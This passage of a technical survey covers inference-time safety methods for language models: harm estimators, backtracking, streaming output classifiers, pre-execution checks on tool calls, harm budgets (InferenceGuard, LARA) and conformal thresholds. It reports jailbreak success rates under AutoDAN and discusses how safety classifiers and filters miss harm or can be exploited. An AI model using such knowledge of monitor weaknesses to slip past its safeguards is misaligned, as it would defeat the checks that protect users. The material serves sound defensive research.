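Under AutoDAN, 37 per cent of attacks succeeded, although only 15.5 per cent of responses had no reset. So in at least a fifth of all attacks, the model discarded its draft and then wrote a harmful response anyway. The researchers mention that a provider could return a fixed refusal after any reset, which would have prevented these failures.

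Deleting the whole response is wasteful when only one phrase is at fault. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes BSAFE, which trains the model to go back to any point in the response and replace only the part that breaks a rule. Developers can adjust how readily it does so for each kind of violation. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) points out that BSAFE still has to rewrite the problematic segment. Its model instead writes one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back.

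Thananjeyan and colleagues faced a similar choice in robotics. They judged that returning the robot to its starting position, as some earlier methods do, can be impractical or inefficient. Their recovery policy steers the robot to a nearby safe state instead.

### Random backtracking with imperfect estimates

A developer who wants to leave the base model's weights alone still has to decide when the system goes back and how far. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, derive a rule from the value estimates. Their algorithm, VGB, treats all the possible responses to a prompt as a tree, in which each prefix branches into longer ones, and takes a random walk on it. Write v̂ for the estimated safety value. At prefix s, each step works as follows:

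1. With probability one half, stay at s.
2. Otherwise, give each next token a the weight π(a | s) · v̂(s, a), and give the move back by one token the weight v̂(s).
3. Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

From the prompt, the walk can only move forward, and from a finished response it can only move back.

With exact values, the averaging property makes the forward weights add up to v(s), which is also the backward weight, so the walk goes back as often as it goes forward. At the example prefix, both are 0.7175. Suppose instead that the estimator gives a prefix a safety value of 0.90 but gives only 0.05 after every next token. Then 95 per cent of moves from that prefix go back, since 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05) is about 0.95. The walk usually retreats when every candidate looks bad, so it doesn't need a ceiling.

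It also corrects errors in the estimates. If all the weights at s are multiplied by the probability that the base model writes s, the link between s and the longer prefix (s, a) has the same weight in both directions. That weight is the base probability of the longer prefix times its estimated safety value. In the long run, a walk with this symmetry visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response has only one link, whose weight is its base probability times its final verdict, 1 for safe and 0 for harmful. Errors in the estimates for unfinished text therefore affect how long the walk takes, but not the relative frequencies of the finished responses, which match those of the Bayes rule with exact values.

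Sampling that only moves forward cannot go back to correct errors. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model chooses among the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a response is acceptable if it never contains *c*. If the estimator overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10 per cent, forward sampling picks *a* 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. This shifts about 32 per cent of the probability from some responses to others over 300 letters, and about 81 per cent over 3,000. In another of their examples, the estimates lag one token behind the truth, so forward sampling gets no guidance, but a system that can go back can undo a bad token one step later. A harm estimator trained with a smoothness penalty might lag similarly.

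The theorem behind VGB requires exact verdicts on finished responses. It also requires an error level ε such that, for every unfinished prefix,

1/(1 + ε) ≤ v̂(s)/v(s) ≤ 1 + ε

If both conditions hold, the number of steps needed grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴, where H is the number of tokens or blocks in a response. The walk may end on an unfinished response and have to restart, which raises the total to about H³. The researchers say a small change brings it back to H².

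The focal-loss estimates for the four example tokens satisfy the inequality with ε = 0.5, because the largest relative error is at D, whose safety is estimated as 0.15 instead of 0.10. The condition is hardest to meet where few safe continuations remain. Estimating a safety value of 0.01 as 0.10 is an error by a factor of ten, which multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 10,000, while estimating 0.95 as 0.90 hardly matters. If a prefix has no safe ending, the estimate must be exactly zero.

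A calibration test can't establish this condition because it checks averages, not every prefix. Knowing that every estimate is within, say, 0.05 of the truth isn't enough either, because the researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee when only the absolute error is limited. They also prove a result that doesn't need exact final verdicts and requires errors to be limited only on average over acceptable responses. It guarantees only that most acceptable responses don't become much rarer than they should be, and the number of steps grows as H⁵.

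For a 300-token response, H² is 90,000, so a walk over single tokens is impractical. If the response is split into ten blocks, H² is 100, but the system then has to find good blocks by drawing them from the base model. The number of draws needed at each step depends on how much more likely a block is under the safe distribution than under the base model. If the only safe block is a refusal with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the system needs about 10,000 draws to find it.

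They tested VGB on strings of brackets, short Python tests, sentences without the letter "e" and some artificial problems, none of which concerned harm. On the Python task, VGB matched the correct mix of test lengths more closely than forward sampling, with an error of 70 against 92, and showed no clear difference on the other two measures. To save time, they stopped each walk at its first finished response, which can bias the results.

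### Handing over or refusing

Handing generation over to a safer model is the closest match to Recovery RL. The safer model has to read the whole prefix, because it can't use the base model's cached results, and the style of the response may change. The harm estimate also no longer applies, since it assumes that the base model will finish the text. Recovery RL hands control back after a single action, but a text system should let the safer model finish the response, because a fixed base model is likely to head toward the same harm again.

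A model that answers prompts safely may still write harmful text when it continues a half-written response. Without resets, the Llama model of Zhang and colleagues wrote harmful text for about 5 per cent of dangerous prompts, but for 85 per cent when the response already began with words of agreement. Its training included fewer than 1,400 pairs of responses about safety, so a better-trained model might do better. Still, it is safer to delete the first model's draft and give the second model only the prompt. If the second model has to continue the draft, its training should include bad openings, just as Recovery RL used examples of violations to train its recovery policy.

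A fixed refusal needs no second model and can't contain anything unexpected. The system should delete the draft before inserting the refusal, because the judge labels the whole response, including any instructions left above the refusal. It should also end the response after the refusal. Lenin and colleagues instruct their guard to treat a response that refuses and then complies as unsafe, and the published examples of value-filtered decoding include such responses.

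### Stopping a response that the user is already reading

All of these fallbacks except ending the response work best if the user hasn't seen the draft. An interface can remove text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it. If the system shows text as the model writes it, the system has to predict the harm before the harmful words appear.

One compromise is to hold back the newest tokens in a buffer. At 50 tokens per second, a 32-token buffer delays the display by 0.64 seconds, regardless of the response's length. If the estimator raises an alarm within 20 tokens of the start of a harmful passage, the user sees none of it, and the system can still replace the text in the buffer. If the alarm comes after 50 tokens, the user will have seen the first 18.

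Zhang and colleagues report that on dangerous prompts, resets added an average of one second before the first token that the user gets to keep. But the program can't predict resets, so to avoid ever showing text that it later deletes, it would have to wait until the response was complete.

Companies that offer chat assistants use streaming classifiers, which read a response as the model writes it. A classifier that writes out its verdict in words is too slow for this, because it would have to write a new verdict after every token. HaloGuard 2.0, by Lenin and colleagues, instead adds a small output layer to a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. At each token, this layer turns the model's hidden state into the probability that the response is unsafe, so reading the response once gives a score for every prefix. Generation stops after two high scores in a row or a single very high one.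 Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token as safe, unsafe or controversial, and the developer decides whether to stop at a controversial label.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an output classifier with a value head, a layer that outputs a number without generating tokens. Most of the classifier's estimated compute goes to reading the text. For simplicity, the estimate assumes that the classifier reads complete outputs rather than a stream of tokens.

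The next version checks responses in two stages. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe that uses little compute examines the internal activations of Claude, the company's language model, in every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds that this classifier examines the response together with the rest of the conversation, because attackers could exploit classifiers that examined only the output. The United Nations University article *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* says that the probe flags about 5.5 per cent of exchanges and that the final decision weights the probe's score at 55 per cent and the classifier's at 45 per cent.

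Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable, because each one leads only to a further check. The final system refuses 0.05 per cent of production traffic, so if the figures describe the same traffic, fewer than one in 100 flagged exchanges ends in a refusal. UNU gives 0.38 per cent for the earlier version. It calls both figures false positive rates, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the 0.05 per cent as a refusal rate, which would include correct refusals.

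Anthropic reports about 1 per cent extra computation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system needs 40 times less computation than a single classifier that reads every exchange. Sending only 5.5 per cent of exchanges to that classifier would reduce computation by a factor of about 18, so the system must save computation in other ways too, perhaps by using a smaller second classifier.

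These figures don't measure how many harmful responses the system misses. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break through the defences. This tests the system against deliberate attacks better than a sample of ordinary traffic does, but the number of hours doesn't show what share of attacks the system detects.

### Checking actions before they happen

Many language models can also call tools, for example to send an email, delete a file or make a payment. The model writes the call as text, and the system can delete it like any other text until another program carries it out. After that, going back to an earlier prefix removes the record of the action but does not undo it. Without that record, the model may make the same payment again. The system should therefore keep the record of completed actions in the prefix, even when it deletes other text.

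The system has to wait for the full tool call and estimate its harm before running it. Stopping on a score for each token isn't enough, because a delete command may be harmless or disastrous depending on the file name at the end. Recovery RL likewise checks each movement before the robot performs it.

Ending the response is also less safe once a model has begun to act. If it stops after moving half of a company's records to a new database, the two halves may no longer match. The system then needs a way to finish or reverse the job.

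Wang and colleagues describe a robotics method, Leave No Trace, that trains a second policy to interrupt the task before the robot enters a dangerous state and return the robot to its starting state. A developer of a text system can get part of this benefit by replacing permanent actions with reversible ones. The model can save an email as a draft, move a file to a recycle bin or change a copy of a database, and a person or a stricter check can approve the final step. When an action has no reversible version, as with most payments, the system has to rely on the estimate it made before acting, so a lower ceiling on estimated harm makes sense for those actions.

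## Meeting a harm budget while pursuing the task

Most of the methods so far measure usefulness by how closely the system's output stays to the base model's text. A developer may instead have a score for how well each response does its task, and want the highest scores possible within a fixed harm budget. Researchers working on this problem usually measure harm with a cost model, which is a model trained to give higher scores to more harmful text. The budget can limit either the average harm score over many responses or the harm score of every response.

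### Limits on the average and on every response

Suppose the harm budget is 10 and a system writes 100 responses, 90 with a harm score of 2 and ten with a score of 40. The average is 5.8, so the system meets a limit on the average, but the ten responses that score 40 would each violate a limit applied to every response. As many as 21 of the 100 responses could score 40 without pushing the average above 10, if the rest scored 2.

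The average covers all prompts as well as all responses. If the ten harmful responses are the answers to every question about weapons, the system stays within its limit even though everyone who asks about weapons gets a harmful answer.

If the judge only labels responses harmful or safe, each response gets a harm score of 1 or 0. A limit of 0.05 on the average score then allows up to 5 per cent of responses to be harmful, while any limit below 1 on every response allows none. A limit on each response is therefore more flexible than a ban only when the judge scores degrees of harm.

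### InferenceGuard's running balance

InferenceGuard, from Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aims to keep every response within budget. A cost model gives each new token a safety cost of zero or more, while the task score arrives only at the end. The system starts with a balance z equal to the budget and updates it after each token:

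zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

Here cₜ is the token's cost and γ is the discount. When γ is 1, each cost is subtracted from the balance, so a budget of 10 and costs of 2, 0, 5 and 4 leave balances of 8, 8, 3 and −1. A lower γ makes later costs count for less, so at 0.99, a cost of 100 at token 300 uses 4.9 of the original budget. In Recovery RL, the discount controlled how far ahead of harm a warning came. For text, a γ of 1 makes more sense because harm at the end of a response is as bad as harm at the start.

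Harm scores can't be negative, so a response that has exceeded its harm budget can't get back under it. The system can therefore enforce the final limit by checking the total at every token. This also means that a later paragraph refuting an earlier one can't reduce the total.

Tracking the remaining budget comes from earlier work in reinforcement learning. It gives a robot's policy new information, because the robot's position doesn't show how much of the budget it has used. In language generation, the prefix already contains all the text that counted against the budget, so in principle the remaining budget adds no information. In practice, providing it saves a small network from working out the total from the text.

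If a response exceeds its harm budget, InferenceGuard replaces its task cost (the negative of its task score) with a penalty. This penalty is infinite in the theory and a large number in the program. With an infinite penalty, a policy can have a finite expected cost only if its probability of exceeding the budget is zero.

A robot can't control everything that happens after it acts, so if the penalty for exceeding its harm budget is finite, it might accept a small chance of doing so in return for a better result. In text generation, nothing random remains once the system has chosen its tokens. Without discounting, the best response therefore stays within budget as long as at least one response within budget has a task cost below the penalty.

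Ji and colleagues trained a critic that takes the base model's hidden states and the remaining budget as input. One output estimates the probability that some budget will be left at the end, and the other estimates the final task cost. To train the critic, the researchers sampled five responses to each training prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF and labeled every prefix with the outcome of its full response, as CD-FUDGE does. If the cost model can score unfinished text during generation, a simpler version of the system uses those scores directly.

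The system then searches over blocks:

1. The base model writes several candidate blocks.
2. If the critic gives a block a probability above 0.5 of staying within budget, the block's score is its predicted task cost. Otherwise, its score is the penalty.
3. The system keeps the blocks with the lowest scores and continues from each of them.
4. When a response is finished, the actual balance replaces the critic's prediction.

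The cut-off of 0.5 is lenient. If the harmful responses in the running example are those that overspend, the cut-off rejects D but accepts A, which is then compared with B and C only on the task. The check on finished responses can still reject an overspending response that began with A, but only if another finished candidate is within budget.

When every block fails, the program forbids each failed token at the position where it appeared, then draws again. This prevents exact repeats, but the base model can write the same sentence one position later. Repeated failures also push the model towards tokens to which it assigns low probability.

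### What "almost surely safe" requires

Ji and colleagues' theorem covers the problem in which the penalty is infinite. If an optimal policy exists and its expected cost is finite, it keeps responses within budget almost surely (with probability one), and no other policy that does so performs the task better. The table compares the theorem's assumptions with the working system.

| Assumption | Working system |
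|---|---|
| The cost model measures harm correctly | A trained model, which makes errors |
| No token has a negative cost | True if the developer replaces negative scores with zero |
| Some policy stays within budget on every prompt | Usually true, because a refusal should cost little |
| The system follows an optimal policy | A search among a limited number of blocks |
| The penalty is infinite | A large number, which can be enough for text |
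| The hidden states determine all costs and transitions | Plausible, but a small critic may not extract everything it needs |

The proof that an optimal policy can work from hidden states also assumes bounded costs and some continuity in how costs and transitions depend on those states.

The critic also departs from the theorem because it was trained on responses that the base model finished alone, whereas the theorem's value function assumes that the system will choose the best token at every later step.

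A simpler program can provide the same guarantee that every response stays within the harm budget, without a critic or a search. It checks each finished response with the cost model and replaces any that exceeds the budget with a fixed refusal that the developer has confirmed is within it. But InferenceGuard's search may find a useful answer where the simpler program would refuse.

### Reported safety rates

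Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with two base models. It kept 91.04 per cent of responses within the harm budget for Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100 per cent for Beaver-7B-v3, which was trained for safety. These figures are from the 2025 preprint, which Ji and colleagues (2026) later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

A response counted as safe if its total cost was at most 10, as measured by the same cost model that defined the budget. Errors in that model therefore can't explain why 8.96 per cent of the Alpaca responses failed. Either the search must have found no response within the budget, or the critic must have steered it away from one. If the researchers used all 3,400 test prompts, about 305 responses exceeded the budget. Replacing those responses with a fixed refusal would have raised the measured safety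 rate to 100 per cent.

The Beaver result also does not demonstrate success with probability one, since 3,400 responses without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.09 per cent. More seriously, neither rate measures how many responses a person would call harmful. The researchers also left jailbreak prompts to future work.

With Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard's highest-cost responses had costs just under the limit. This fits the theory, in which staying further below the limit brings no benefit. It also means that a small underestimate by the cost model could put a response's true cost over the limit.

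The researchers also tested several other methods with a fixed penalty per unit of cost. Some had a reasonable average cost, but all of them produced responses that exceeded the budget. They were also too cautious when the answer was already safe, which lowered their task scores. Best-of-N and beam search did better when the running balance replaced the fixed penalty, but not as well as InferenceGuard.

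Tracking the remaining harm budget didn't help methods that choose one token at a time, because it has no effect on them until the budget runs out, and by then they can't change earlier tokens. ARGS could stay within budget, but mostly by giving very short answers.

Those short answers point to a weakness in adding up costs over tokens. If a cost model gives harmless tokens an average cost of 0.02, a harmless 500-token answer uses the whole budget of 10. A developer should therefore plot total cost against length for harmless responses before choosing a budget.

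Harm estimates also shouldn't be added up across tokens, because each one already covers the whole rest of the response. If the estimate stays at 0.2825 for ten tokens, the total is about 2.8, although the probability of harm hasn't changed. A running total suits harm that builds up gradually, such as instructions spread over several paragraphs that would each pass a check alone.

### Lagrangian Reward Augmentation

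Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, limit the average cost instead. Their method, LARA, starts from a problem that an earlier method, Safe RLHF, solves by retraining the model. The aim is to find the policy q that

maximises E[r] − β · KL(q ‖ π) subject to E[c] ≤ τ

Here r and c are the reward and cost of a finished response, τ is the budget, and β sets the weight on divergence from the base model. The averages cover both prompts and responses.

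LARA puts a price p on each unit of cost (λ in the paper), so a response's score becomes r − p·c. For a fixed price, the derivation for whole responses in the section on reweighting gives the best policy:

probability of response y ∝ π(y) · e^((r(y) − p·c(y))/β)

Substituting this into the objective, with the constraint priced in, leaves a function of one number:

g(p) = β · E[ln Z(p)] + p · τ

For each prompt, Z(p) is the average of e^((r − p·c)/β) over the base model's responses, and E averages over prompts. The dual problem is to find the value of p that minimises g.

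The slope of g at a given penalty weight is the harm budget τ minus the average harm at that weight, so g reaches its minimum where average harm equals the budget. As the weight increases, average harm falls at a rate equal to the variance of harm within each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Variance is never negative, so raising the weight never raises average harm. A program can therefore find the weight by bisection, moving up when average harm is over budget and down when it is under. If the policy meets the budget at a weight of zero, the weight stays at zero. The argument requires that some policy has average harm strictly below the budget.

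*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) had already used this reduction for training, with a separate penalty weight for each of several constraints. A developer who wants to limit several categories of harm could set a weight for each.

### An example with two kinds of prompt

Suppose that 94 per cent of prompts are ordinary and 6 per cent are dangerous. For both kinds, half of the base model's responses are harmful (harm score 1) and half are safe (harm score 0). Harmful responses earn 1 more unit of reward than safe ones on ordinary prompts and 5 more on dangerous prompts. The harm budget is 0.05, which allows 5 per cent of responses to be harmful, and β is 1. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses at several penalties per unit of harm.

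| Price | Ordinary prompts | Dangerous prompts | Average | Average with best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 99.3 | 74.7 | 100 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 95.3 | 31.0 | 6 |
| 4.9 | 2.0 | 52.5 | 5.0 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

When the penalty weight on harm is zero, the system optimizes only for reward and writes more harmful responses than the base model. A weight of 4.9 meets the harm budget, but more than half of the responses to dangerous prompts are still harmful.

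The last column tests Chittepu and colleagues' claim that the calibrated price solves the average-cost problem for methods that choose between complete responses, such as best-of-N. The price is exact for the policy in the formula, which samples responses at random in proportion to their weights, but best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring candidate. At a price of 4.9, a harmful response to a dangerous prompt scores 0.1 more than a safe one, so best-of-20 returns a harmful response almost every time and goes over budget.

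The researchers recommend using at least as many candidates as there were responses per prompt in calibration, because with fewer the penalty weight on harm would be too high. This advice also implies that the right weight depends on N, the number of candidates. A developer could avoid the mismatch by running best-of-N on the stored calibration responses and choosing the lowest weight that meets the harm budget.

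The researchers present LARA only as a heuristic for methods that steer token by token. The reward and cost are defined for finished responses, but these methods put a single score for the prefix in the exponent. As with the exponential rule, the resulting policy differs from the best one for whole responses, and so does its average cost. The researchers point out that these methods make this approximation with any reward, so LARA doesn't introduce it.

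### Calibrating the price

To find the weight on harm, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts and replaced the averages in g with averages over these samples. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting weights. They intended this as a precaution against users whose prompts differ from the calibration prompts. But resampling the same 2,000 prompts only measures the uncertainty from having a limited sample, not what weight other kinds of prompt would require.

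The researchers also prove that the estimated price approaches the true one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but their bound is too loose to be useful with 20 responses per prompt. For example, if rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, prices lie between 0 and 1, and β is 1, the part of the bound that depends on the number of responses allows an error of about 345 in the average cost, which can't exceed 1. Reducing that part to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt. Testing the price on held-out prompts would show a developer much more about its accuracy.

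### Experiments with LARA

The main experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. For the Llama model with best-of-20, the researchers report the following harm penalty weights and average harm scores.

| Budget | Price | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
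| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | None | Impossible to meet |

Best-of-20 met every feasible budget, usually with about 0.13 to spare. The researchers claim that any lower weight on harm would exceed the budget, but at a budget of −4.00, interpolating between the reported results suggests that a weight of about 0.4 would be enough. The cautious percentile may explain part of the difference. Near the limit of what the base model can do, the weight rises about tenfold for a small reduction in harm, and the system then chooses almost entirely by estimated harm.

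The researchers trained the cost model on comparisons between responses, so a cost of −4 doesn't correspond to a definite amount of harm. They set the budget at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two models started with different average costs. The budgets therefore don't measure how much harm anyone is willing to accept.

The researchers also compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 test prompts, scoring the responses with separate reward and cost models. On Llama, best-of-20 with the calibrated harm penalty had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Safe RLHF, which changes the weights, did better. The token-level methods were more harmless but less helpful than the unsteered model.

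When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, changing the harm penalty made little difference to the ratings for best-of-20, even when the penalty was zero. The researchers attribute this to the judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the judging models, so they argue that it mostly gave a single rating for quality. But it rated the token-level methods as more harmless when the penalty rose, so it could evidently detect some improvements in safety. The differences among the 20 candidates may have been too small to matter. Human ratings of responses chosen with no penalty and with the calibrated penalty would help settle this.

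### Choosing between the limits

The table compares both methods with the harm ceiling used in filtering.

| | Harm ceiling | InferenceGuard | LARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked during generation | Harm estimate for each prefix | Remaining budget and predicted outcome | Nothing with best-of-N, and a score for each prefix with token-level methods |
| Set by the developer | Ceiling | Budget, penalty and size of the search | Budget, which calibration turns into a price |
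| Promised under ideal conditions | A limit on the probability of harm for each prompt | Every response within budget | Average cost within budget |

The ceiling provides a guarantee between the other two in strength. It allows some harmful responses, but a low rate of harm on ordinary prompts can't make up for a high rate on dangerous ones.

A limit on average harm is reasonable for minor harms such as rudeness, where ten mild cases may be about as bad as one case ten times worse. For weapons instructions, a developer needs a limit on each response, or at least a separate limit on average harm for dangerous prompts. A system can use both kinds of limit by rejecting any finished response that exceeds a strict budget for severe harm, then ranking the rest by task score minus a penalty for minor harm. If none remain to rank, it can refuse.

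## Setting the threshold and working out what it guarantees

A developer who filters tokens has to choose a ceiling on estimated harm. If the estimates were exact, almost any ceiling would prevent all harm. With real estimates, the developer can prove a limit on needless changes to safe responses but has to measure how much harm gets through.

### What exact harm values would guarantee

We assume that the harm values are exact, every response ends within a fixed number of tokens, and the judge always gives the same response the same verdict. We also assume that the prompt's own harm value is at or below the ceiling.

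At every step, the base model can write at least one allowed token. By the averaging property, the prefix's harm value is the average of the harm values of its possible next tokens. The prefix's value is at or below the ceiling, so those tokens' values can't all be above it. The filter picks an allowed token, which keeps the longer prefix at or below the ceiling, so the same argument applies to the next token. A finished response has a harm value of either 0 or 1, and 1 is above the ceiling, so the response must be safe.

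This result follows from the definitions and holds for any ceiling below 1, even 0.99. Einbinder and colleagues state a weaker result, that the response is safe with probability at least one minus the ceiling. Only the weaker result holds if the judge's verdict on the same text can vary, because a finished response can then have a harm value between 0 and 1.

With exact values, the ceiling therefore controls how early the filter acts, not how much harm gets through. The Bayes rule also guarantees a harmless output for any prompt with a harm value below 1. The exponential rule can't guarantee this, because at any finite strength it leaves every token some probability. If the next token decides the outcome and the base model has a 40 per cent chance of choosing a harmful one, a strength of 5 reduces that chance to 0.45 per cent.

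If a prompt starts below the ceiling, any harm that remains under filtering must come from errors in the estimates, too few candidates or a judge that is wrong about what is harmful. The number of candidates matters most when the prefix's harm value, h(s), is near the ceiling, u. The forbidden tokens can have a total probability of at most h(s)/u, because otherwise they alone would push the average above h(s). With a harm value of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.30, at least 83 per cent of the base model's draws are acceptable. But if the harm value is 0.98, the ceiling is 0.99 and the next token decides the outcome, only 2 per cent of draws are safe, and there is a 45 per cent chance that 40 draws will all fail.

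In the published experiments, errors in the estimates seem to have been the main problem. At the mildest setting on HH-RLHF, 17 per cent of responses were harmful, but only 0.5 per cent used the fallback. In nearly all of the harmful responses, every token passed the filter, including the last, so the estimator gave the finished response an acceptable score. More candidates wouldn't have helped. A wrong judge is also unlikely to explain these failures, because the same model supplied the training labels and the final verdicts.

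### A limit on needless changes

Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on false interventions that also assumes exact values. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a prompt safely, vₜ the safety value after t tokens, and c the safety threshold, which is one minus the harm ceiling. The filter changes a safe response if vₜ falls below c at any token. The theorem limits the probability of this to

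[c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − p) / p]

The proof tracks how much the odds of harm have changed since the prompt:

Sₜ = [(1 − vₜ) / vₜ] · [p / (1 − p)]

By Bayes' rule, Sₜ is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the first t tokens among harmful responses divided by their probability among safe ones, and it starts at 1. Among responses that end safely, each possible next token a occurs with probability P(a | s, safe) and multiplies the ratio by P(a | s, harmful) / P(a | s, safe). The average multiplier is therefore the sum of P(a | s, harmful) over all tokens, which is 1. So among safe responses the ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

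By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k. If we stop the process as soon as it reaches k, its average is still 1. The stopped cases contribute at least k times their probability to that average, so their probability is at most 1/k. The safety value falls below c exactly when Sₜ rises above [(1 − c) / c] · [p / (1 − p)], and substituting this threshold for k gives the theorem.

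Counting responses gives the same limit. Suppose a prompt produces a safe response with probability 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5. Of 1,000 responses, 50 are harmful. When a response first falls below the threshold, it is more likely to end up harmful than safe, so the safe responses that fall below can't outnumber the harmful ones. At most 50 of the 950 safe responses, or about 5 per cent, therefore fall below the threshold.

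The table gives the limit for three prompts, the last of which has the same harm value as the example prefix.

| Harm ceiling | Safety threshold | Prompt safe with probability 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.7175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0% | 5.3% | 39% |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.4% | 12% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.1% | 47% | No limit |

A limit of 92 per cent rules out very little. At the example prefix, a ceiling of 0.30 changes 42.5 per cent of safe responses at the first token, and later tokens can increase that share. The theorem is most useful for prompts that the base model nearly always answers safely, which is also where needless changes are most annoying.

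The counting argument also works for a mixture of prompts. If 140 of 1,000 responses are harmful, a ceiling of 0.77 changes just under 5 per cent of the 860 safe ones. With exact values, the same ceiling would also prevent all harm on prompts that start below it. On HH-RLHF, which has about the same rate of harm, the real filter made no measurable difference to safety when it was allowed to change that share of safe responses. A better estimator could therefore improve the results far more than a better choice of ceiling.

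The theorem limits needless changes and says nothing about missed harm. A filter that never rejects a token satisfies it perfectly.

### Setting the ceiling with imperfect estimates

Once the filter uses estimates, Sₜ may no longer be a martingale and the theorem may fail. Einbinder and colleagues replace it with a conformal procedure, which sets the threshold by ranking examples and needs no assumption about the accuracy of the estimates:

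1. Collect prompts like those that users will send, and let the base model answer each one without steering.
2. Keep the n responses that the judge labels safe.
3. Record the lowest estimated safety value that each response reaches at any token.
4. Choose a target α for the rate of false interventions, and use the highest threshold that leaves at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of these lowest values below it. The brackets mean rounding down.

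The researchers used 1,000 held-out examples per dataset. In HH-RLHF, about 86 per cent of these were safe. With 860 safe responses and a target of 5 per cent, (n + 1)α is 43.05, so the developer sorts the 860 values and sets the threshold at the 43rd lowest, which leaves at most 42 below it.

A new safe response is equally likely to take any of the 861 places in the combined ranking. The filter changes it only if it takes one of the lowest 43, so the probability of a false intervention is 43/861, or 4.99 per cent. This guarantee holds for any estimator. A bad estimator leads to a looser threshold, and one that gives random scores meets the same guarantee but provides no protection against harmful output. In the researchers' tests, the measured rate of false interventions stayed close to the target.

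The 5 per cent is an average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. For a single set of 860, the true rate will usually be between about 3.6 and 6.5 per cent. The true rate varies more with smaller sets. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) used 112 harmless video streams to set a threshold with a target of 1 per cent, and measured a rate of 3.5 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 8.7 per cent. With so few streams, a true rate above 1.4 per cent, the lower end of that interval, would occur for about one calibration set in five.

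The ranking argument also requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new response with any calibration response would not change their joint probability. This holds if the developer draws the calibration prompts at random from the same source as the new ones and keeps the base model, its sampling settings and the judge the same. A new group of users, another language or an updated base model can violate this assumption.

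For example, suppose answers to medical questions make up 2 per cent of the calibration responses, and the filter changes 60 per cent of the safe answers to those questions but only 3.9 per cent of the other safe answers. Overall, it changes 5 per cent of safe answers. If answers to medical questions later grow to 20 per cent of safe responses, the overall rate rises to about 15 per cent, although the filter hasn't changed. Even before the shift, the filter would have changed most of the safe answers to medical questions. A separate calibration for medical questions would protect the people who ask them, if the developer has enough examples.

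Reducing false interventions also makes a system miss more harmful cases. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied conformal thresholds to classifiers that screen emails. For one Claude model, the share of legitimate emails flagged fell from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent, but the share of bad emails caught also fell, from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent.

### Why missed harm is harder to limit

A developer can measure false interventions by replaying stored responses from the base model and checking, for each possible ceiling, whether the filter would reject any of their tokens. Missed harm also depends on what the system writes after a rejection, which the stored responses don't contain. At strict settings, most of the output comes after a rejection, so the calibration set doesn't include it.

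Conformal risk control, the general method behind the procedure, also requires that the error never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. False interventions meet this condition in reverse: they never fall as the ceiling is lowered, because a lower ceiling rejects at least as many of the stored responses. Lowering the ceiling doesn't always reduce harm, however. In the four-token example, suppose the estimator is right about A, B and C but gives D a harm of 0.05 instead of 0.90.

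| Harm ceiling | Tokens left | True expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | A, B, C, D | 0.2825 |
| 0.10 | B, C, D | 0.165 |
| 0.05 | C, D | 0.2625 |

Lowering the ceiling from 0.10 to 0.05 removes B, which was fairly safe, and raises D's share of the remaining probability from 10 to 25 per cent. A very low ceiling can also reject every candidate, and the fallback then determines the output.

The experiments contain small reversals of this kind. With 80 candidates per token on HH-RLHF, the share of harmless responses was 0.965 at an allowance of 0.65 and 0.950 at 0.85. These differences are within sampling error, so they don't prove that the stricter setting was worse, but a developer can't assume that it was better.

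*C-SafeGen* (2026) claims a conformal limit on the harm of steered text. The system splits a response into claims, uses an existing guardrail model to reject those that look unsafe, and switches to a safer way of sampling if it gets stuck. The method gives a risk limit for each combination of settings, or a developer can set an acceptable level of risk and find which combinations meet it. Limits like these still depend on the judge and on new prompts resembling the calibration prompts.

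### Testing the steered system directly

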